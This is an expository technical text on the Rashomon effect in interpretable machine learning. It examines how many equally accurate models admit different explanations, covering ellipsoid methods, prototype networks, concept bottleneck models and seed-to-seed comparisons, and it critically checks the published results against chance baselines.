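Least squares returns the single best pair of weights for the ornithologist's data, so she would not necessarily get 0.82 and 0.18 if she repeated her analysis. Across fresh samples of n birds, the wing weight has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n(1 − r²)). At r = 0.95, that is 0.32 for 100 birds and 0.03 for 10,000, while the range permitted by the 1% tolerance is the same for both. With 10,000 birds, her procedure will therefore almost always produce weights close to (0.5, 0.5), even though a wide range of explanations is compatible with good accuracy.

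### From two weights to an ellipsoid

The argument carries over to any number of weights. Let w be the list of all the weights and w\* the list with the lowest loss. At w\* the loss has no slope in any direction, so nearby its value depends mainly on its curvature:

L(w) ≈ L(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

H is the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives at w\*. The models whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε are then those with

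(w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*) ≤ 2ε

This inequality describes an ellipsoid centred on w\*. It extends √(2ε/λ) from the centre along each axis, where λ is the curvature in that direction. For the wing and tail at r = 0.95, λ is 0.1 along the swap and 3.9 in the direction where both weights rise together, so the ellipse is about six times as long as it is wide.

The ellipsoid is exact for squared error, but for the logistic losses used in classification it is an approximation that gets worse further from w\*. For logistic regression, Dong and Rudin instead drew 500 lists of weights at a time, discarded those with too high a loss, fitted an ellipsoid to the rest, and repeated the process until the shape settled.

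A linear model scores an input x by multiplying each weight by the matching feature and adding up the products. *ElliCE* (2026), which looks for advice to rejected applicants that would hold under every good model, gives the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid assigns to x. The highest score follows by symmetry, so the limits are

w\*ᵀx ± √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x)

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) solves the same optimisation problem to find the attributions on which good models agree. If x contains a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, the formula gives the limits of weight j:

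w\*ⱼ ± √(2ε · (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)

The same formula therefore gives the range of both a prediction and the contributions behind it. When r = 0.95, the prediction for the bird one standard deviation above average in both lengths can range from 0.90 to 1.10, while the wing's contribution can range from 0.18 to 0.82.

### No ranking fits every good model

Many users only want to know which feature matters most. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that correlated features can make even this question unanswerable for a class of models as a whole, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. They consider three properties of a feature ranking. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class, and complete if it orders every pair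 of features.

Suppose the wing is more important than the tail in one model and less important in another. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say the wing. A stable ranking then puts the wing first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second. Therefore no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the class contains two such models.

If the data are symmetric in two features, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution unchanged, then swapping them inside a model produces another model with the same expected loss and the two importances reversed. For example, a model with weights (0.82, 0.18) has a counterpart with weights (0.18, 0.82).

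The theorem applies to built-in explanations as well as post-hoc ones because it requires only a non-negative importance score, such as the absolute value of a weight. A linear model that displays its own weights gives a ranking that is faithful and, barring ties, complete. That ranking therefore cannot also be stable across a class of models that rank two features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importances over many trained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features, which gives up completeness.

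However, "stable" is defined so strictly here that a single contrary model violates it, even if training never produces that model. The paper also argues that a randomised training procedure that treats two features symmetrically will rank each of them first half the time. Real features are rarely so evenly matched, and the paper acknowledges that a deterministic procedure with a single result avoids this problem.

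### Noisy labels leave more models standing

The ornithologist set her tolerance at 1% of her lowest error. If her scales were less accurate and the lowest error rose from 1 to 4, the same 1% would allow an increase of 0.04 instead of 0.01, and d would double. At r = 0.95, the wing weight could then range from −0.13 to 1.13. If the tolerance were fixed at 0.01, less accurate scales would not change the range, because random errors in the measured mass add the same amount to every model's expected error.

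Classification behaves differently. Suppose a clerk flips each yes-or-no label with probability ρ. A model that was wrong on a share L of the cases is now wrong, on average, on a share

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

Randomly flipping a fraction ρ of the labels multiplies the difference in accuracy between any two models by 1 − 2ρ. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, a model that was two percentage points less accurate than the best looks only one point less accurate, so it falls within a one-point tolerance.

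Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, measured this effect on 12 datasets. They flipped up to 25% of the labels, drew 25 noisy versions at each noise level, and counted the sparse decision trees of depth four in the Rashomon set. On average, both the number of trees and the number of distinct ways they classified the data rose with the noise. The average disagreement between these classifications also rose on most datasets, but stayed about the same on FICO and Bar, probably because their labels were already noisy. The paper cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong.

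The theory is weaker than the measurements. Semenova and colleagues proved that label noise raises an upper limit on the average disagreement between good models. With a one-point tolerance, the limit is 22% of cases at an error rate of 10% and 45% at an error rate of 30%. They have no matching lower limit, and they say the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Rudin later wrote, without that reservation, that noise in the world causes the Rashomon effect.

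Their other proof concerns ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It shows that noise in the features raises the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of all models under consideration that are good. The Rashomon set itself gets smaller, because the noise acts like a stronger penalty, which Dong and Rudin point out shrinks the set. The ratio rises only because the range of models under consideration shrinks faster. Noisy features can therefore narrow the choice of explanations, even though noisy labels enlarge the set. In the bird example at r = 0.95, adding random errors with a variance of 0.05 to both lengths raises the loss that a swap adds from 0.1d² to 0.2d². With the tolerance fixed at 0.01, the wing weight can then move by 0.22 instead of 0.32.

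Semenova and colleagues use the ratio to explain why simple models do so well on noisy data. Noise makes complex models overfit, and analysts who notice this in validation switch to a simpler class. A larger share of the models in that class are good, as calculations on 19 datasets confirmed. This argument favors interpretable models, but it also implies that they are most attractive on datasets where many of them are about equally good. The experiments counted trees and predictions, so they did not test whether those models' explanations differ.

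### A family of ProtoPNets from one trained network

The earlier example of prototypes 414 and 415 came from Proto-RSet, which Donnelly and colleagues used to extend the ellipsoid method to image classifiers. They freeze the backbone and the prototypes, so each photograph has a fixed list of similarities to the prototypes, and the last layer becomes an ordinary logistic regression on that list. The regression's loss has a single lowest point, and they compute the ellipsoid around it, as *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) had done for additive models.

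With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, a full last layer has 400,000 weights, and H has 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues let each prototype count only towards its own species. This reduces the layer to 2,000 weights and H to four million entries, but it also rules out arguments of the form "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a gull".

A user can do three things with the ellipsoid. To sample a model, the program picks a random direction v and a random number κ between 0 and 1, and moves away from the best weights:

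w = w\* + v · √(2κε / vᵀHv)

To remove prototype j, the program intersects the ellipsoid with the plane wⱼ = 0. The result is a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can then remove another prototype. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every model in the computed set uses prototype j, and the program reports this. To require a prototype, the program keeps only the models in the half-space wⱼ ≥ α. The remaining set is no longer an ellipsoid, which makes further editing harder, but a standard optimisation still finds the best model that meets the requirement or shows that the set contains none.

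Removing one feature or prototype can increase the weight of another. In the bird example, dropping the tail raises the error by 0.024 at r = 0.95, which exceeds the tolerance, and by 0.005 at r = 0.99, which is within it. At the higher r, the best weight for the wing alone is 0.995, almost twice its old value. The weight of prototype 415 rose in the same way when prototype 414 was removed. In another network, removing a prototype of the least auklet, a small seabird, raised the weight of a second prototype from 5.0 to 9.0.

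One prototype can replace another that looks different if their similarity scores rise and fall together across the training photographs. The scores for a head and a wing might do this when most photographs show the whole bird.

They tested the method in 18 settings, pairing each of three datasets (birds, cars and dogs) with six backbones. In each setting, they used 72 hours of GPU time to search for a good reference network, then computed the ellipsoid in less than 20 minutes. The tolerance allowed training loss up to 10% above the lowest. This doesn't directly limit accuracy, so they checked accuracy separately on test images. When they removed up to 100 random prototypes, test accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly, and each removal took a few seconds at most. Test accuracy also held steady when they required up to 100 random prototypes to have at least an average weight.

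Setting the weights of removed prototypes to zero reduced accuracy, which confirms that the remaining weights had to change. Deleting the prototypes and refitting the other weights also preserved accuracy but took longer. Many sets of reasons therefore fit the data about equally well. However, the test was mild, because the search gave each bird species 8 to 16 prototypes, or at least 1,600 in total, and removing 100 eliminated at most about 6% of them.

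### Coloured squares and skin lesions

A user study tested whether people could use this freedom to correct a model that was right for the wrong reasons. Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 of the 200 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet on the altered set. Twenty-seven of its 1,509 prototypes clearly showed a square instead of a bird. The researchers asked people recruited online to remove such prototypes. They rejected 20 of the 51 people who finished, for finding fewer than three of the 27 or removing more than two prototypes that came from photographs without a square.

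The remaining 31 each removed 81 prototypes on average, in about 34 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computation. Validation accuracy, measured on photographs without squares, fell by half a percentage point. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that retrains the network with a penalty on rejected prototypes, took 94 minutes of computation for the same requests. With that method, accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10.4.

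In this study, the tolerance was 20% of the training loss. The network that relied on the squares and the edited networks that largely did not were both within it, so training loss gave little reason to prefer the edited ones. People could tell them apart because the prototypes were visible. The correction was incomplete, since 7 of the remaining prototypes still focused on squares in the one edited model that the researchers inspected closely.

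In the second case, which concerned skin cancer, Donnelly and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. Of its 21 prototypes, 10 either showed something other than the lesion or duplicated another prototype. When they removed nine of these, test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. According to Proto-RSet, every model in the set required the tenth. When they removed all ten, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

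### What the fixed backbone leaves out

The tenth prototype was essential only relative to the other 20, and it could be removed once the same backbone had more patches to choose from. Donnelly and colleagues added 25 random patches from the training images as new prototypes and computed the ellipsoid again. They could then remove all ten of the original targets, along with nine of the new prototypes that showed mostly background. The resulting model had 27 prototypes and exactly the same accuracy as the original network.

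A different backbone would presumably allow still more explanations, since it could respond to features of the lesion that the first one ignores. An ellipsoid around one last layer therefore covers only part of the range of explanations that accuracy permits. Donnelly and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that Proto-RSet is not the entire Rashomon set.

The ellipsoid also overstates how much the weights would vary if only the last layer were retrained. That layer's loss has one lowest point, so refitting it with a new seed would return the weights to w\* each time, apart from small differences in where the optimisation stops. The other models in the ellipsoid are good enough to use, but training does not tend to end there. Full retraining also changes the backbone and the prototypes, which Proto-RSet keeps fixed.

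Most of Proto-RSet's models therefore fall outside what Apicella and colleagues call the empirical Rashomon set. The same drawback applies to other shortcuts that Feng and colleagues list, such as transforming a trained network's internal values or applying dropout during prediction.

### Latent spaces without fixed axes

Retraining can also change a network's internal numbers without changing any prediction. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the transformations that make this possible. The freest case consists of two linear layers in a row, with weight tables W₁ and W₂. For any invertible matrix g,

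W₂W₁ = (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁)

The right-hand side has different values between the two layers but the same output for every input. If those values are the explanation, the explanation changes at no cost in accuracy. For example, a model that adds up a head score and a wing score with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 is equivalent to one that uses their sum and difference, the pair from the CKA example, with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, since

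0.4(head + wing) + 0.2(head − wing) = 0.6 head + 0.2 wing

A user of the first model would read that the head matters three times as much as the wing, but would not find that comparison in the second model's weights.

Non-linear steps between the layers remove much of this freedom. According to Zhao and colleagues, a layer that uses the S-shaped function tanh still permits renumbering its units and flipping their signs. They list only renumbering for radial basis function networks, which, like ProtoPNets, score an input by its distance from stored centres. The renumberings and rotations that make two ProtoPNets hard to compare do not change the patches, similarities and weights that a user sees.

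In a concept bottleneck model, the human annotations discourage blended scores, because a mixture of "striped" and "brown" would raise the concept error.

### Redundant evidence and the random seed

Correlated features make many explanations possible, but in the linear example training still produced the same one each time. That consistency is not guaranteed for neural networks. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, analysed a case in which the random seed alone determines which evidence a network uses.

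They point out that a person can usually recognise a car from its headlights, its wheels or its windows. In a simplified version of their model, each class has two features, and either one is enough to identify it. Of the training images, 80% show both features of their class, 10% show only the first, and 10% only the second. The random starting weights slightly favour one feature, and the network learns that one first. It then classifies 90% of the images correctly, and those images contribute little to further training. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the other feature, so it memorises them from incidental noise. The network ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones.

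For a given class, each network uses one of two features, each with probability one half. All the networks are equally accurate, but any two use the same feature for that class only half the time, which is chance level. Allen-Zhu and Li contrast this with training problems that have a single lowest point, such as penalised linear regression, where the seed doesn't affect the result.

The proof covers a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data with this structure. The evidence that real networks behave the same way is less direct. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks on small colour photographs, each with a different seed, and heat maps showed the networks responding to different parts of the same cars. But they presented only a handful of these post-hoc heat maps and did not measure agreement between them.

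A second experiment supports the claim that the evidence is redundant. Researchers took the internal values of a trained network, arranged in 160 channels, and trained new networks on all or some of the channels to recognise 100 kinds of object. Accuracy was 81.2% with all 160 channels and 80.1% with 20. If 20 channels are nearly as good as 160, training for accuracy does little to determine which 20 a network relies on.

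A ProtoPNet has several prototypes per species, so it can represent both the beak and the wing, but its training loss doesn't require both. The term that pulls image patches towards prototypes requires only that one patch in each photograph lie close to one prototype of the correct species, and ten prototypes that all show beaks can satisfy it. However, the backbone starts from the same ImageNet filters in every run, which may give the same feature an advantage each time.

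## Retraining models that use prototypes or named concepts

ProtoPNets that share a pretrained backbone may all learn the same prototypes, such as beaks and wings, or the prototypes may depend on the random seed. Retraining could show which, but there is little direct evidence for image models with prototypes. Researchers have trained several of these models more than once, but have mostly compared the accuracy and size of the runs without matching prototypes across them. The evidence on concept bottleneck models is better, partly because their concepts have the same names in every run and need no matching.

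### Five prototype trees

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a binary decision tree. At each branching point, the network checks the photograph for one prototype and sends it right if the prototype is present and left if not, until the photograph reaches a leaf that names a species. The explanation is this path, which passes at most nine prototypes on the bird photographs, whereas a ProtoPNet has 2,000.

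They trained five trees on the birds, with a mean accuracy of 82.2% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. After they pruned the leaves that favoured no species, the trees had 201.6 prototypes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The trees almost had to be similar in size, because a binary tree with one leaf for each of 200 species has 199 branching points, and any accurate tree without unnecessary leaves ends up near that number. The same holds for the 196 types of car they used, where the minimum is 195 and the five trees averaged 195.4.

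They also measured the distance from each learned prototype to the nearest patch of a training photograph, which averaged 0.002. Nauta and Seifert later cited this check in their discussion of consistency. A small distance means that the patch shown to the user closely represents the learned vector. However, five trees could all pass this check with patches from entirely different birds. The ProtoPool check has a similar gap, since it concerned only how often species share prototypes.

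The trees do seem to have differed, because averaging the predictions of all five raised accuracy from 82.2% to 87.2%. Two classifiers whose accuracy differs by five percentage points must label at least 5% of the photographs differently, so the average tree disagreed with the group at least that often. In a ProtoTree, a different prediction requires a different path or leaf, so some explanations must have changed from run to run. It remains unknown how often two trees named the same species for different reasons.

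That question matters in practice because some of the prototypes showed background. One tree used a green leaf to tell a gray catbird from a black tern, which the training photographs usually show against sky or water. If all five trees had learned to use the leaf, the photographs would probably be the cause, but if only one had, retraining might have removed the problem.

### Chance levels for the missing ProtoPNet test

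A first test of ProtoPNet would need no new method, since it could simply count how many prototypes come from the same patch of the same photograph in two runs. Chen and colleagues' three runs on each of six backbones would already give 18 pairs of networks with the same design to compare.

Two runs would share very few prototype patches by chance. CUB-200-2011 has about 30 training photographs per species, each with 49 patches, so each species has about 1,470 candidates. If two runs each picked ten of these at random, they would share about 0.07 patches per species, or about 14 among all 2,000 prototypes. Even a match rate of 5%, or 100 prototypes, would be strong evidence that training tends to select particular patches.

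Runs agree more easily when compared by body part, and much more often by chance. The usual window of 72 by 72 pixels covers a tenth of the photograph. Seven of the 15 annotated parts (the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and both eyes) are on or near the head, so one window can contain several of them. Two runs whose prototypes respond to different spots on the head could appear to agree on the beak.

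*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) adds that the window size is arbitrary and that the annotations cover only the bird, although prototypes are also known to learn oceans, tree branches and human hands. A prototype that responds to a branch may have the bird's legs in its window, and it would then be scored as having found the legs. A fair comparison of two seeds would need a control with windows placed at random on the bird.

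Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model's prototypes will stay the same when it is retrained. When Carretero and colleagues removed two mechanisms from OPAL, its accuracy held up, but the consistency and stability of its prototypes within a single network fell markedly. They changed the design, not the random seed, but their result shows that a network can keep its accuracy while its prototypes become much less tied to particular body parts.

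### One topic in three language models

The most detailed comparison of prototypes across seeds is in *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces ProtoT, a language model that predicts the next word of a text. An ordinary transformer passes information between words through attention. ProtoT replaces attention with 32 prototypes in each of its 12 layers, and each prototype controls a channel that carries information from earlier words to later ones.

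A word with internal vector x writes to channel k in proportion to its match with prototype P_k:

share_k(x) = exp(x · P_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(x · P_j / τ)

τ controls how sharply the shares differ, and the 32 shares add up to one. The channel stores a weighted average of what earlier words wrote, in which older words gradually count for less. Later words read from the channels by a similar rule. The prototypes are thus part of the computation, but they have no names until somebody inspects the sentences that activate them most.

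Yordanov and colleagues found a prototype in their original model that responded most strongly to text about COVID-19. They trained two more models with different seeds and found a prototype for the same topic in each, though at different depths. To test what these prototypes did, they blocked writing to each one's channel and measured how the probability of the word "COVID" changed in sentences about the pandemic. They left out sentences in which the model had given the word a probability below 1%. The table summarises the changes relative to the original probability, so a fall from 20% to 18% counts as −10%.

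| Model | Position of the prototype | Sentences | Fell | Rose | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | layer 1, number 14 | 11 | 5 | 6 | −1.7% to +2.3% |
| Seed 124 | layer 7, number 29 | 14 | 6 | 7 | −8.4% to +2.0% |
| Seed 325 | layer 6, number 31 | 16 | 9 | 7 | −22.0% to +27.3% |

Blocking these prototypes made the word more likely about as often as less likely in all three models, though it should have made the word less likely if the prototypes simply supplied the topic. The largest changes in the third model were roughly ten times those in the first. Of the eleven sentences with a result from every model, only one had a change in the same direction in all three. Chance would give two or three, since three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time. Many of the changes are smaller than 1%, so their direction means little, but these results give no sign that the three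 prototypes have the same effect.

Yordanov and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 reliably gets its own prototype, but that the mechanism can differ between seeds. They attribute part of this variation to COVID-19 having no natural opposite, unlike the male and female prototypes they studied elsewhere. In one example sentence, blocking the female prototype lowered the probability of "women" by 16.6%, and blocking the male prototype raised it by 17.0%. But both prototypes came from the original model. Without the same test on the other seeds, it is unclear whether gender gives more consistent results than COVID-19 or the original model happened to produce these opposite effects.

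The evidence that the topic returns is also modest. The researchers chose the topic after seeing it in one model, and each model has 384 prototypes, so they had many chances to find something similar in the others. They did compute a chance level for whether prototypes have themes at all, and the prototypes do tend to have them. When the researchers asked another language model to find a theme in random sets of ten sentences, it rated the theme's coverage at 4.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.9 for the sentences that activated ProtoT's prototypes. They could have used the same procedure to list the themes of all three models and count how many recur, with the overlap between random sets as the baseline.

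### Ten seeds of sensor prototypes

More seeds do not help much if the comparison is loose. *Leveraging Shared Prototypes for a Multimodal Pulse Motion Foundation Model* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the ten-seed comparison of wearable-sensor prototypes described earlier, in which the scatter plots looked nearly identical. Its model, ProtoMM, learned from 794,872 half-minute smartwatch recordings of pulse and movement from 122 people. The plots were made with t-SNE, which flattens vectors with hundreds of entries into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together.

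ProtoMM's design makes similar plots likely even if the individual prototypes differ. The model has 10,000 prototypes, and training forces it to use all of them about equally often within each batch of data. Thousands of points that cover the same recordings evenly will tend to form a similar cloud, even if the individual points are in different places.

Performance also hardly depends on the number of prototypes. For telling stationary from moving wearers, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.871 with 1,000 prototypes, 0.872 with 10,000 and 0.869 with 100,000. If a tenth as many prototypes work equally well, the task can't do much to determine where any particular one should be. Mao and colleagues compare their prototypes to the centres found by k-means clustering, but k-means is well known to find different centres from different starting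 points.

To detect stress, Mao and colleagues freeze the trained network and fit a linear layer to its internal vectors. This calculation bypasses the prototypes, so they are also not a built-in explanation of the model's final predictions. They shape what the network learns, but a wearer could not trace a stress warning back to them. Comparing the prototypes numerically across retrainings would still be easy. Mao and colleagues group them into 15 clusters for illustration, and those clusters could be matched across the 45 pairs of seeds by the recordings closest to each.

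### Ten concept bottleneck models per method

Feng and colleagues trained a set of concept bottleneck models together, rewarding them for scoring concepts differently, and called the set a Rashomon slice. For comparison, they also trained models that differed only in their random seed. Comparing these models with one another tests whether explanations stay the same across retrainings.

The study covers five datasets. AwA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 annotated attributes. Feng and colleagues used all 312 attributes in CUB-200-2011, while the original concept bottleneck study used 112. They kept six attributes as concepts from CelebA, which contains celebrity faces. The other two datasets have no human annotations. For CIFAR-10, a language model proposed the concepts. For HAM10000, which has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, the researchers selected 139 concepts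 from a list GPT-4 wrote.

Every model starts from a pretrained vision transformer, a type of image network, and adds one linear layer for the concept scores and another for the label. Because the transformer is already trained, the seed mainly sets the starting weights of these two layers. Feng and colleagues produced ten models per dataset in each of four ways:

- They trained ten separate models with different seeds.
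- They trained one model with dropout and kept dropout on afterwards, so that each of ten random masks gave a slightly different model.
- They trained ten output layers on a single shared set of concept scores and rewarded them for making different predictions.
- They trained ten models jointly with their own diversity objective.

With M models, the diversity objective minimises

max_m L_label(m) + max_m L_concept(m) − (α/M) · Σ_m D(m)

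Here D(m) is 1 minus the average cosine between the concept scores of model m and those of the other models, and α sets the size of the reward for being different. Using the largest loss instead of the average prevents any single model from becoming more distinctive by becoming less accurate. Models from all four methods were then compared with the seed-only model that did best on validation data, and a model qualified if the sum of its label and concept error rates was at most 0.03 higher than that model's. On CUB and HAM10000, no dropout models or models with shared concept scores qualified.

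### How similar the concept scores were

Feng and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between models' concept scores for two pairs of classes that models tend to confuse. For indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, it was 0.80 between models that differed only in random seed, 0.98 between dropout models and 0.61 between models trained to differ. For bobcats and leopards, it was 0.85, 0.99 and 0.16. They regard the similarity between seed-only models as a weakness, which they call "conceptual collapse", because independent runs learn similar concepts that may not separate the two classes. The same similarity would be desirable to someone who wanted stable explanations.

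Neither reading should rest on the cosine alone, because all the models learn from the same annotations. Suppose that scores could only be +1 or −1, and that two models each got a share a of them right, with unrelated errors. They would agree on a share a² + (1 − a)² of the concepts, and their expected cosine would be

(2a − 1)²

The calculated cosine is 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.85 at 96%. Real scores also vary in size, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows that two networks can reach a cosine of 0.80 or 0.85 just by learning the same answers.

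Two models can have a low cosine even when they agree on which concepts are present. For example, suppose both models score all 85 concepts of an animal with the correct sign, but one gives "stripes" a score of 20 and every other concept a score of 1 or −1, while the other does the same with "claws". Their cosine is 123/484, or 0.25. The training objective can therefore lower the cosine by changing how confident each model is about each concept. This may be how the bobcat and leopard models reached 0.16 while their concept accuracy stayed close to that of the reference.

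### How different the top-ten lists were

The second comparison concerns how the models use the concepts. Feng and colleagues ranked each model's concepts by their importance over the whole dataset, took the top ten, and counted how many different concepts appeared on at least one qualifying model's list. Ten identical lists would give a total of 10. If the lists were random draws from p concepts, any given concept would be missing from one list with probability 1 − 10/p and from all ten with that probability to the tenth power. The expected total is therefore

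p · (1 − (1 − 10/p)¹⁰)

The table compares Feng and colleagues' totals with these two extremes.

| Dataset | Concepts (p) | Ten identical lists | Different seeds | Trained to differ | Ten random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 85 | 10 | 43 | 59 | 61 |
| CUB | 312 | 10 | 51 | 63 | 87 |
| HAM10000 | 139 | 10 | 36 | 57 | 73 |

Changing only the seed introduced many new concepts. The total for these models was about two thirds of the way from identical lists to random ones on AwA2, just over half on CUB, and about two fifths on HAM10000. The models trained to differ came very close to random lists on AwA2, but not on CUB or HAM10000. On CIFAR-10, the totals were 36 for different seeds and 61 for models trained to differ.

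These fractions assume that all ten models qualified, but the totals guarantee only a smaller number. Four lists of ten can't contain 43 different concepts, so at least five seed-only models must have qualified on AwA2. By the same reasoning, at least six qualified on CUB and four on HAM10000. If only that many qualified, random lists would have covered about 40, 55 and 36 concepts, nearly the same as the observed 43, 51 and 36, and the lists would show no agreement beyond chance. What the totals mean therefore depends heavily on how many models qualified, though so few would be surprising because accuracy usually varies little between seeds.

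Some concepts are useful for telling animals apart and others are nearly useless, so even unrelated models would tend to choose the useful ones. This may also put the realistic chance total below 61 on AwA2, in which case the agreement between seeds is weaker than the table suggests.

The ranking, by contrast, may exaggerate the differences. Feng and colleagues computed importance with SHAP, although they could have taken it directly from the weights, since the label is a weighted sum of concept scores. Near ties for tenth place could also inflate the totals. The average overlap between pairs of lists, along with the same count for the top five and top twenty, would show by how much.

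### The same scores put to different use

The models with shared concept scores show most clearly that identical scores can support different reasons at nearly the same accuracy. They all produce exactly the same scores for a given photograph, so the cosine between their scores is 1. But together, the top-ten lists of the qualifying models covered 33 different concepts on AwA2 and 19 on CIFAR-10. The researchers had rewarded these models for making different predictions, so the totals do not show what would happen under ordinary training.

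The explanation lies in the weights of the last layer, because the annotations don't specify how much "stripes" should count towards "tiger". AwA2 constrains these weights unusually little because it assigns attributes to whole classes, not to single photographs. If the concept scores were perfect, every photograph of a tiger would have the same 85 scores, and the dataset would contain only 50 different lists of scores, one per animal. Only those 50 lists would constrain each class's 85 weights, so the weights could move in at least 35 independent directions without changing any prediction. The weights for the wing and the tail have the same freedom when their correlation is exactly 1.

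In this idealised case, the random seed would also affect the final weights. Plain gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect the training predictions, so the random starting values in the other 35 directions would remain at the end of training. Feng and colleagues' models fit this case only approximately, because real concept scores differ from photograph to photograph and they used a more elaborate optimiser. Even so, moving the weights in those 35 directions lowers accuracy only slightly.

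Concept scores can also contain information about the label beyond what their names describe, which researchers call concept leakage. If a network scores "stripes" a little higher for tigers than for zebras, the label layer can use the difference to identify tigers, even though the annotation for both animals is "yes". Feng and colleagues measured leakage on AwA2 as the extra information about the label that a predicted concept contains compared with the true one. The excess averaged 18.4% of the information needed to identify the animal in models trained without the diversity reward, and 15.7% in models trained with it. Two runs could thus use the same concept name for scores that contain different extra information, and comparing the names would not reveal the difference.

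When equally accurate models use concepts differently, the same correction can affect them differently. Users of a concept bottleneck model can overwrite a concept score they believe is wrong, and the label changes accordingly. Feng and colleagues tested this on photographs of tigers by reversing five scores at a time from a group of eight that included "orange", "stripes" and "claws". When the same five scores were reversed, some models lost no accuracy on tigers while others lost up to 99.5 percentage points. The test used models trained to differ, so it shows how far apart equally accurate models can be. Retraining with a new seed would probably produce a smaller gap.

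The concept annotations do limit how much the models can differ. On CUB, a stronger reward for diversity lowered concept accuracy and risked pushing models outside the tolerance, while on AwA2 the models could often become more diverse with little loss of accuracy. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 models from 10 to 30, the test loss rose slightly and the models differed less, on average, in how they used the concepts. This could mean that the data allow only a limited number of clearly distinct ways to use the concepts, although a harder optimisation problem would have the same effect.

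### Whether a fixed library settles the weights

If concept names stabilise the scores, a complete and permanent list of concepts might stabilise explanations as a whole. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes the idea of a fixed list furthest. For this paper, the company Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into a library of more than 33,000 concepts, and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. It then trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to represent text using these concepts before predicting any words.

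In simplified form, the model's score for a word y is

score(y) = Σ_i c_i · (e_i · w_y) + the contribution of everything unnamed

where c_i is how strongly concept i is present, e_i is the vector that represents the concept inside the model, and w_y is the output vector for the word. The sum is exact, so the model can state how much each concept added to each word.

A shared library of named concepts helps with retraining because the explanations from every run use the same vocabulary. It also rules out reasons that no person could name, at least in the part of the score that passes through the library.

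But the vocabulary only determines which concepts can appear in an explanation. The model learns the concept values, c_i, from the labels, and it learns each concept's effect on each word, e_i · w_y, by predicting text. If "hospital" and "medical treatment" usually occur together, training can shift part of the effect from one to the other with little loss of accuracy, as it could with wings and tails in the bird models. A larger vocabulary probably contains more such pairs.

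Geometry gives another reason for doubt, because many different combinations of the 33,000 concept vectors add up to exactly the same vector. This happens because there are far more concepts than dimensions: language models of this size typically represent each position in a text by a vector of about 4,000 numbers. Combinations with the same sum give identical predictions, so only the concept labels can favour one over another, and only as far as the model has learned them.

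On CelebA, too, models whose lists of important concepts contained the same items used those concepts quite differently. The dataset has only six concepts, so every model's top-ten list contains all six. For the task of predicting wavy hair, Feng and colleagues compared the ten models trained to differ. Overall accuracy was comparable, but the gap between younger and older faces in the share of wavy-haired people correctly recognised ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points across models.

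The unnamed part of the score is another source of variation. No list of concepts covers everything in a text, so models of this type add an unlabeled channel for the rest. Two runs could rely on this channel to different degrees. The run that relied on it more would give a shorter explanation for the same word, and the missing reasons could not be compared by name.

The paper reports that larger models are more interpretable. They predict the concepts more accurately, separate named from unnamed information more cleanly, and pass more of each prediction through the named concepts. These are all properties of a single model. To test whether the library also makes reasons repeatable, researchers would have to train the model with several seeds and compare the contributions c_i · (e_i · w_y) for the same text. By chance, two top-ten lists from 33,000 concepts would share only 0.003 concepts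 on average. Near-synonyms would have to count as partial matches, because otherwise a switch from "hospital" to "medical treatment" would look like complete disagreement.

### Lists that change with the data

Automatically generated concepts can be the same in every run, just like concepts chosen by human annotators. Feng and colleagues generated the concepts for CIFAR-10 and HAM10000 automatically before training, so all ten models learned the same list. A team that repeated the whole procedure might start from a different list. For the skin lesions in HAM10000, Feng and colleagues ranked the candidate concepts by how well they separated each of seven diagnoses in the training images, and kept the top 20 for each. A new sample of patients could reorder the candidates near the cut-off, and some concepts would then drop off the list before any model was trained. Retraining with a new seed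 can't reveal this instability, because the seed doesn't affect the list.

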